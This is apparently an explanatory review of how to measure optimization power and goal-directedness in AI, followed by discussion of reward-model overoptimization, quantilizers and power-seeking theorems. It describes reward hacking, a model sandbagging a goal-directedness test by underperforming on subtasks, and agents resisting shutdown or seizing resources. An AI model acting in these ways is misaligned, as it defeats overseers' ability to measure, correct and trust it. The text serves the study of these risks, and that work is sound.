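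Under Flint's definition, the bottle cap is not an optimizer. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. A commenter on Filan's post made a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on the bottle. It would stay on in a huge range of circumstances, even when people tried to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only if nobody twists it.

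Flint's answer to the liver example is less satisfying. He says that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This may be right, but to judge how dangerous an AI model is, a regulator has to ask about one part of a larger system. If that question has no general answer, Flint's definition is better suited to studying whole deployments than to comparing models.

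Definitions of this kind also miss some real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts thought experiments that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose one robot tidies a room while a second stands by to tidy it if the first doesn't. The room would have been tidy anyway, so the first robot scores zero bits, even though it did all the tidying. An AI agent with many copies ready to take over its task would score zero for the same reason.

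Filan wants a definition based on how a system works inside, so that someone could check its code without running it. That would be a major advantage for safety, since one purpose of identifying a dangerous optimizer is to avoid switching it on. In a later review of the post, he wrote that nobody had found such a definition, as far as he knew.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example in a conversation with Filan, argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimizer" for two very different things. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best it has found. Keeping the best of 16 answers from a language model is selection. Trying a bad option does no harm, because only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world. Each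 move has consequences and affects which moves are possible later.

Selection is much easier to measure than control. The selection process contains both the options and the criterion, so one can compare the chosen option with a random one. For the missile, one has to imagine the paths it didn't take, decide what an unguided missile would have done, and perhaps infer its target. An AI agent working on someone's computer is also a controller in this sense, so measuring its optimization power poses the same difficulties.

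Demski arranges systems on a scale. A bottle cap has no sensors and no way to act. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Plants are like very complicated thermostats, with no explicit target inside them. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formula. A chess program is a controller in the game, but it uses selection internally when it considers many possible moves before making one. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires internal search, includes the chess program and excludes the plant. Demski thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before internal search appears, and that a controller without search could be powerful and badly misaligned, though it wouldn't plan to behave well only until it was strong enough to betray people.

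He suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a higher one. He doesn't propose a formula, and he says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction. The distinction is useful here mainly as a warning about evidence. A program's success at selection shows how well it finds good options according to its own model, but its success at control depends on whether that model is right about the world.

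### Must something that acts like an agent be built like one?

Filan's hope of finding optimizers by looking inside systems would be more realistic if strong steering always required a certain kind of machinery. The agent structure problem is the question of whether it does. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair describes this machinery as a model of the world, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values for choosing among those results.

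The question matters because agent structure is what makes a system dangerous, according to *Behavior versus structure* from the Dovetail wiki. A system that acts like an agent in some tests might not do so elsewhere unless it is built like one.

The obvious counterexample is a look-up table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. With the right entries, it could copy any agent perfectly without modelling or planning anything. But the number of rows grows exponentially with time. Altair therefore proposes considering only policies with descriptions shorter than some limit, reasoning that whatever compresses the table might have to be agent-like. Alternatively, one could test policies in a wider range of environments, including some the table has no rows for. The environments need to be varied in any case, because if they were all simple mazes, following the left-hand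 wall would succeed every time.

Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a model must contain, based on how many parameters it has, how long it ran and how well it did. That minimum would rise toward the maximum as the running time grows, the performance approaches the ideal and the permitted number of parameters shrinks (though not so far that it excludes a real agent). Altair says that this isn't yet a conjecture, because he hasn't defined most of its terms, including "agent structure". He adds that a disproof would be just as exciting.

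Even a proven theorem might guarantee very little structure in today's large language models, however well they perform. A limit on length is informative only if it is tight, and these models have enough parameters to store a great many learned responses.

### Charging for complicated goals

The second group of answers begins with a policy and looks for a goal that explains it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a measure that excludes invented goals by charging for their complexity. In outline,

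goal-directedness of π = max over *U* of [ −log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well as π on *U*) − *K*(*U*) ]

where π is the policy, *U* is a utility function and *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The term with the logarithm is Yudkowsky's measure, with random policies as the baseline distribution. The maximum means that the policy gets the score for whichever goal explains it best.

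Suppose a mouse makes 30 left-or-right choices in a maze, and only one route leads to the cheese. A random route has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of reaching it, so a mouse that takes the right route gets 30 bits. If a 10-bit program can specify the goal of reaching the cheese, subtracting its length leaves a score of 20 bits. A mouse that takes an arbitrary route also gets 30 bits for the goal of following exactly that route, but specifying the route takes about 30 bits, so its score is about zero.

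This is an elegant answer to the original difficulty, and it stays close to optimization power. But no program can calculate *K*(*U*) for every utility function, and its value depends on the programming language. A system with a complicated goal also has to do something very improbable before its score rises above zero. That seems right as a standard of evidence, since simple explanations deserve preference, but such a system could still be dangerous before its behaviour gave it a high score.

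### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, exclude invented goals in another way. They consider only goals that concern variables they have chosen in the environment, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

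To turn this into a number, one needs to know what behaviour a goal predicts. A perfect optimizer would be too strict a model, because an incompetent mouse can want cheese too. For every level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves that level, since it assumes the least about how the system works. They then find which of these model policies best predicts what the system does, and compare it with a prediction that all actions are equally likely. The result is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

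MEG = max over β of the average under π of Σ [ ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, *d* is a decision, *s* is the situation in which the system makes it, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all decisions. The model policy π_β depends on a rationality parameter β. For a single decision, it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's expected utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action.

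In the simplest example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The model that best predicts the mouse gives that move a probability of 0.8, so e^β/e^−β = 0.8/0.2 = 4 and β = ln 2. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

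A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since reliably missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than reliably getting it, and they note that one could attach a minus sign to such scores. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out. The measure therefore avoids the problem of arbitrary units, which is why attempts to put utilities into a measure in bits failed. However, longer tasks allow higher scores, because the maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions.

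If nobody knows the goal, MEG is the highest score for any utility function over the chosen variables. In the mouse's case there are only three utility functions to consider: liking cheese, disliking it and being indifferent. With more variables, one can train a neural network to represent the utility function, but training may not find the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the score, with the goal known and unknown, in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and an unhelpful wind. As they made the policy more random, the score fell toward zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, testing an optimal policy at each size. The score for the actual goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, much as an easier target is worth fewer bits of optimization. But the score with an unknown goal stayed high, because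 the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it appeared to pursue only those. The goal that best explains an agent's behaviour can therefore differ from the one the designers set.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and the original difficulty returns. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs therefore wouldn't be very informative. If the variables leave out what the system's goal concerns, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

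They also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it must be at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. This could be useful for monitoring, because someone looking for long-term goals can find evidence of them in the system's near-term effects.

### Do language models try as hard as they can?

MEG rises when a system gets better at reaching a goal, so it mixes ability with effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given, and measure it as

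GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the Information Gathering task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so averaging several readings would give a better estimate. In the Cognitive Effort task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and interrupted it 20% of the time with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The Combined task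 also required the model to measure the blocks.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately. For Information Gathering, for example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how tall the towers would be if the model made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest.

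They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built poor towers.

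The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers knocked down a tower of 15 blocks and watched whether the model rebuilt it. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model, at least for stacking blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

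A low score could have other causes. A model might know how to do each part but not how to combine them, although judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right plan. Long transcripts can also make models worse, but the Gemini models generally did better than on the full task when the researchers gave them the parts one at a time in a single long conversation. Developers may also have trained models to finish quickly, which would encourage the models to skip measurements. The eight models tested are now far behind the best, and the researchers left out the reasoning models of the time because those models often made up the environment's replies.

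### A weak system can be fully goal-directed

On Plan and Execute, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers as a task on its own, but it did no better than the others on the full task, so it got a lower goal-directedness score.

A model can build taller towers than another and still score lower, as these invented figures for Information Gathering with five blocks show. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a weak model measures so badly that its best effort would average 16 cm, and it does average 16 cm. Its score is 1. A stronger model could average 17 cm but takes too few measurements and averages 16.5 cm, so its score is 0.75.

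Goal-directedness in this sense is therefore separate from optimization power. The weak model achieves less improbable results but uses all of its ability. A highly capable system that uses little of its ability might still affect the world far more, and it might become even more powerful if someone found a better way to make it use the rest. MEG is closer to optimization power but also differs from it. A mouse that always chooses correctly between left and right has the highest possible MEG for that problem, even though the problem has only two options.

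### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness. In their view, a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system and does not reveal an underlying property of that system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG handles both cases well. When no action affects the utility, the model policy is random for every value of β, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But if MEG measures evidence, 0 is the right score, because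 the mouse's behaviour provides none. They allow that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle these cases too, by considering what the agent is able to do. In the black hole case, though, actual, random and best performance are all the same, so its formula gives zero divided by zero.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry, and it might settle for cheese tomorrow. An experimenter can separate two of these goals by setting up a situation where they lead to different actions, but other goals will always fit everything the mouse has done so far. Under Kosoy's measure, we would choose the simplest, which is a reasonable bet but could be wrong. But we may not need the exact goal to track danger. If every goal that predicts an agent's behaviour well involves keeping people from shutting it down,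 it doesn't much matter which one is correct.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and measure the first, but the score would be valid only until the second mouse adapted. This seriously limits MEG's use on AI agents that deal with people and with one another.

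Another way to try to avoid these problems is to look inside the system. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity, using systems trained with frequent or rare rewards as examples. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a related idea. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognize it. The experiment is weak evidence about large models, because the networks were very simple and the classifier was given raw weights rather than activity.

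Some researchers recommend putting agents in realistic simulations and watching how their behaviour develops, without assuming anything about their goals. This approach depends on how closely the simulation resembles real use, which keeps changing. The same researchers accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them, which seems reason enough to keep using these measures. Optimization power also depends on a choice of baseline, but it can still be informative if everyone states and uses the same one.

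### What could someone calculate today?

| Measure | What it requires | Possible for a language-model agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Flint's robustness | Many runs with disturbances, and a way to weigh them | In part |
| Altair's agent structure | A definition of agent structure | No |
| Kosoy's measure | The shortest program for every possible goal | No |
| MEG | A simulated environment and a choice of variables | Only in small environments |
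| Everitt and colleagues' measure | A given goal and a task that divides into parts | Yes |

Robustness is easier to test for software than for most physical systems. Developers can run a coding agent in a sandbox, delete some of its files halfway through, and see whether it still completes the task. They could also start many runs from different states and look for recurring outcomes that nobody asked for. The random actions in Plan and Execute were a simple test of this kind. But developers can't combine the results into one figure comparable between agents.

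Everitt and colleagues' measure is the only one in the table that researchers have calculated for a range of large language models, but it takes the goal from the prompt, so it provides no direct evidence about any other goal the model might have. A model could also easily game it by deliberately doing badly when tested on the separate parts, which would make its abilities look worse and raise its score on the whole task.

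MEG could help developers test an existing suspicion about a hidden goal. They could build a small simulation, choose a variable such as whether the agent keeps its administrator access, and check whether some goal concerning that variable predicts what the agent does. They would need to run different policies in the simulation, because MacDermott and colleagues can't calculate the score from recorded behaviour alone. The result might not carry over to deployment, since two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations.

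## Why would stronger optimization make a system more dangerous?

Two arguments link stronger optimization to danger. The first is based on Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a system's objective is slightly wrong, harder optimization finds the cases where the objective is most wrong. The second is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for a very wide range of goals. A stronger optimizer should therefore do more of both, at people's expense if necessary.

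### Pushing on a proxy

The Goodhart argument has three premises. First, developers can't write down everything they want, so they optimize a proxy, such as a score that predicts human ratings. Second, the proxy matches what they want fairly well on ordinary outcomes but overrates some unusual ones. Third, the harder a process selects for a high proxy score, the more it favours outcomes that the proxy overrates. For example, an agent that earned points for hitting checkpoints in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect them instead of finishing the race. An agent that could barely steer would probably never have found this strategy.

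Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimize a language model to score well on it. Checking whether the answers really improve would take a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

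The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the results, one for keeping the best of *n* answers and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. Roughly, α sets how much optimization helps early on, and β sets how soon it starts to hurt. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it predicted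 the results well for samples of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxy models had a lower β, so they can withstand much more optimization. In an invented example where α is 1 and someone uses best-of-*n* to optimize as far as *d* = 3, the whole gain in gold score has disappeared if β is 1/3, but if β is 1/10 the gold score is 2.1 and still rising.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models, but it counts against assuming that a more capable model overoptimizes more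 under the same optimization pressure.

### KL divergence doesn't compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-*n* did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Best-of-*n* stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model that the previous step produced, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

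KL divergence also rises when a model changes its style without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change could alter the model's behaviour a lot but add little to the divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but shouldn't be used to compare different ones. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

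This is a serious problem for someone who wants a tracking variable, even in a setting where researchers can measure everything. Two developers could report the same number of nats, but one model might be well short of its peak and the other far past it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization, with similar curves, in methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements served as the gold standard, the formula for reinforcement learning fit these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalizing long answers, a common remedy, didn't cure overoptimization and may have made it worse.

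*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the picture. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion, it finds that

performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. More optimization helps until *K* reaches a level set by log *M*, and after that only more data helps. The logarithm makes this expensive. To double the useful amount of optimization, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million.

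The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for best-of-*n* and for policy tilting, which makes answers more likely the higher they score. This suggests that how much optimization is safe depends on how much the proxy has learned about what people want. It doesn't show that KL divergence works as a common scale, because step-by-step reinforcement learning, which used KL very differently, wasn't one of these two methods.

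### When does a wrong proxy fail badly?

Optimizing for an imperfect proxy doesn't have to make things worse. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the true score, on average, by half as much as the proxy score, because the other half of the gain is luck. More selection always helps in this case, but by less than the proxy score suggests. Researchers call this shortfall regressional Goodhart.

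Gao and colleagues attribute the falling gold scores mainly to a different effect, extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and in adversarial Goodhart, a system deliberately manipulates the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that the four kinds appear at roughly successive levels of optimization power, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that their curves might not hold once models were capable of it.

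*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimizing a proxy reward depends heavily on how rare very large errors are. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true quality of an answer plus an error. The error has a light tail if the probability of very large values falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, as it does in a bell curve, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than every exponential curve.

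Suppose errors have a heavy tail, with a 1/*t*² chance of exceeding *t* points. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a million. If a model learns to give such answers one time in a hundred, and otherwise answers as before, its average reward rises by about 10 points or more, while the KL divergence from its earlier behavior is only about 0.08 nats. The model could get the same gain from errors above a million in one answer in 100,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If errors instead had a light tail, with an e^−*t* chance of exceeding *t* points, getting that gain from rare, large errors would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large the errors were.

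With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get arbitrarily high reward while hardly changing. Kwa and colleagues prove this in general and call it catastrophic Goodhart. Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but here the penalty is almost zero. Despite the name, the theorem doesn't show that the answers get worse. If true quality has a light tail, it ends up about where it was before optimization.

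They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes quality rise without limit. So optimizing a wrong objective very strongly can still lead to an excellent outcome.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences of tokens that would get extreme scores from one of the models. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward with a KL divergence of over 13 nats, whereas the policy in the heavy-tailed example gains a large reward with very little divergence.

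This is less comforting than it sounds, because they concede that independence seems to fail in practice. The falling gold scores also suggest this, since optimization would have kept helping if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. A proxy can therefore fail without a heavy tail if its errors grow in the kinds of answers that optimization favours.

### Should developers limit optimization?

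*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. The paper first points out that a trained model never satisfies its training objective perfectly, because its capacity is limited, its data are finite and training stops before finding the best solution. The objective also never exactly matches what the developer wants. A gap between what the developer intends and what the system does is therefore unavoidable.

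Maier and his co-authors then draw on mathematical work about how the proxy relates to the goal among the highest-scoring candidates. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the gap between proxy and goal, optimization keeps helping. As the gap's tail becomes heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero, and optimization becomes useless. If the tail is heavier still, the correlation becomes negative and further optimization does harm. They call this last case the strong Goodhart regime and consider it a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They say developers should stop training early or restrict the capacity of models, because nobody can tell in advance where the harm starts.

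The claim that there is always a gap is hard to dispute, but not knowing which regime we are in doesn't make the worst one likely. Maier and colleagues do give a reason to expect it: human preferences are complicated, and the gap can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. That is a good reason to worry, but it isn't an estimate of how likely the worst regime is, and the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular families of distributions.

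Their proposal also has a problem, because nobody can know that a given limit stops short of the breaking point without knowing where that point is. Restricting capacity could also backfire, since larger reward models withstood more optimization in the gold-model experiments. An alternative is to keep correcting the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model *k* times over the same total distance would add β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same and distances add up from one round to the next. But this works only if people can judge the new answers and the system lets them correct it.

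### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way to limit optimization. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would choose the highest-scoring plan. Taylor's quantilizer starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as those human traders would make, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q*.

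Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely human plans, and exactly one would crash the market. Suppose also that this plan gets the highest score.

| Share *q* | Average percentile of chosen plan | Chance of a crash | KL divergence from human plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0.1% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 95 | 1% | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 99.5 | 10% | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100% | 10 bits |

Sampling from the top tenth of human plans, rather than from all of them, brings most of the benefit and raises the chance of a crash to only 1%. Choosing the single best plan gains almost nothing over sampling from the top hundredth and makes a crash certain. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of plans makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so it can multiply the expected harm by at most 1/*q*, however inaccurate the score is for some plans. Keeping the best of ten random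 plans gives a similar guarantee, because no plan can become more than ten times as likely.

The guarantee is only as good as the original distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, but also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Human plans may be a poor guide to what happens when an AI carries out thousands of them at once. Risk also builds up over repeated choices. A quantilizer that made 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of a crash, would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 10% for the humans. A quantilizer also can't do much better than the best humans, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants superhuman results.

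Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits of this kind as unlikely to be worthwhile. The idea behind them is that cheating takes more optimization to discover than the intended behaviour does. But a general limit weakens all of a system's planning, including the planning people want. The paper is more favourable to shortening the horizon by training a system without updates based on distant outcomes. In one experiment, this prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step ways to cheat. A shorter horizon restricts what a system optimizes for rather than how strongly it optimizes, so a measure of optimization power might not reflect the improvement.

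### From useful means to taking over

Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on the details of any proxy. A robot that someone sends to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off, and more money, computing power and information would help with most other tasks too. Nick Bostrom concluded in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

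- Goal Realization. Certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, with catastrophic results.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit to any great degree. The argument for catastrophic risk needs the last and strongest of these claims.

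### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ sets how much the agent values later rewards. The agent follows an optimal policy, which maximizes total discounted reward. Turner and his colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

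They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R* is a reward function and *V*\* is the total reward that an optimal policy gets. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as the agent becomes more patient. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent in a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average reward of the one state it can occupy. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

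The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Suppose a patient agent can shut down or settle permanently in room A or room B, and the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the orders. In general, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as the second. The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach either set of futures by some other action.

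Turner and colleagues don't compare weak optimizers with strong ones. In the example with two rooms, an optimal agent with random rewards shuts down a third of the time, as often as an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random. But strength does matter if it means being able to bring about more outcomes, because shutdown is the best choice for far fewer goals when there are nine rooms instead of two.

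The theorems don't establish which reward functions developers will choose or what training will produce. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that they cover most reward functions, not all, and that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also showed that the tendency to seek power holds for many decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. These include quantilizers, so optimizing less strongly doesn't by itself remove the tendency.

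Strength has a clearer role in an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources among regions of the universe. If the agent values what it could lose in a region at no more than *c*, it will take that region's resources whenever it can gain more than *c* by using them elsewhere. A more capable agent can presumably put resources to better use, so it will take them more often. But Thorstad replies that designers might make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, in which case it would bring resources into that region.

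### Counting goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and his co-authors. The first is that they prove the wrong thing. An agent that keeps its options open has more power in the sense that it is better placed to achieve its goals, but its goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and his co-authors do suggest that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but only as a conjecture.

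Thorstad's second objection is that the threat may be easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

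This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast, because the result depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities, and the environment doesn't determine that. A defender could reply that real agents will care about differences between states outside Dreamland but not between sheep. That may well be true, but it assumes something about what agents want, and the theorems were meant to avoid such assumptions.

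Thorstad argues that we learn little about how an agent will act by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, he would be a criminal under most rearrangements. This doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out as he did, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

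He adds that today's language models understand human values fairly well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands human values but much weaker evidence that it is motivated by them, since what a model says in conversation may not predict what it does when carrying out a task as an agent. Still, he is right that the counting argument alone doesn't show that training will go badly wrong.

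### When power is worth having

The best reply to Thorstad's earlier paper, and to similar doubts from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect rewards over time. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead to final outcomes, and it chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility. A situation gives the agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

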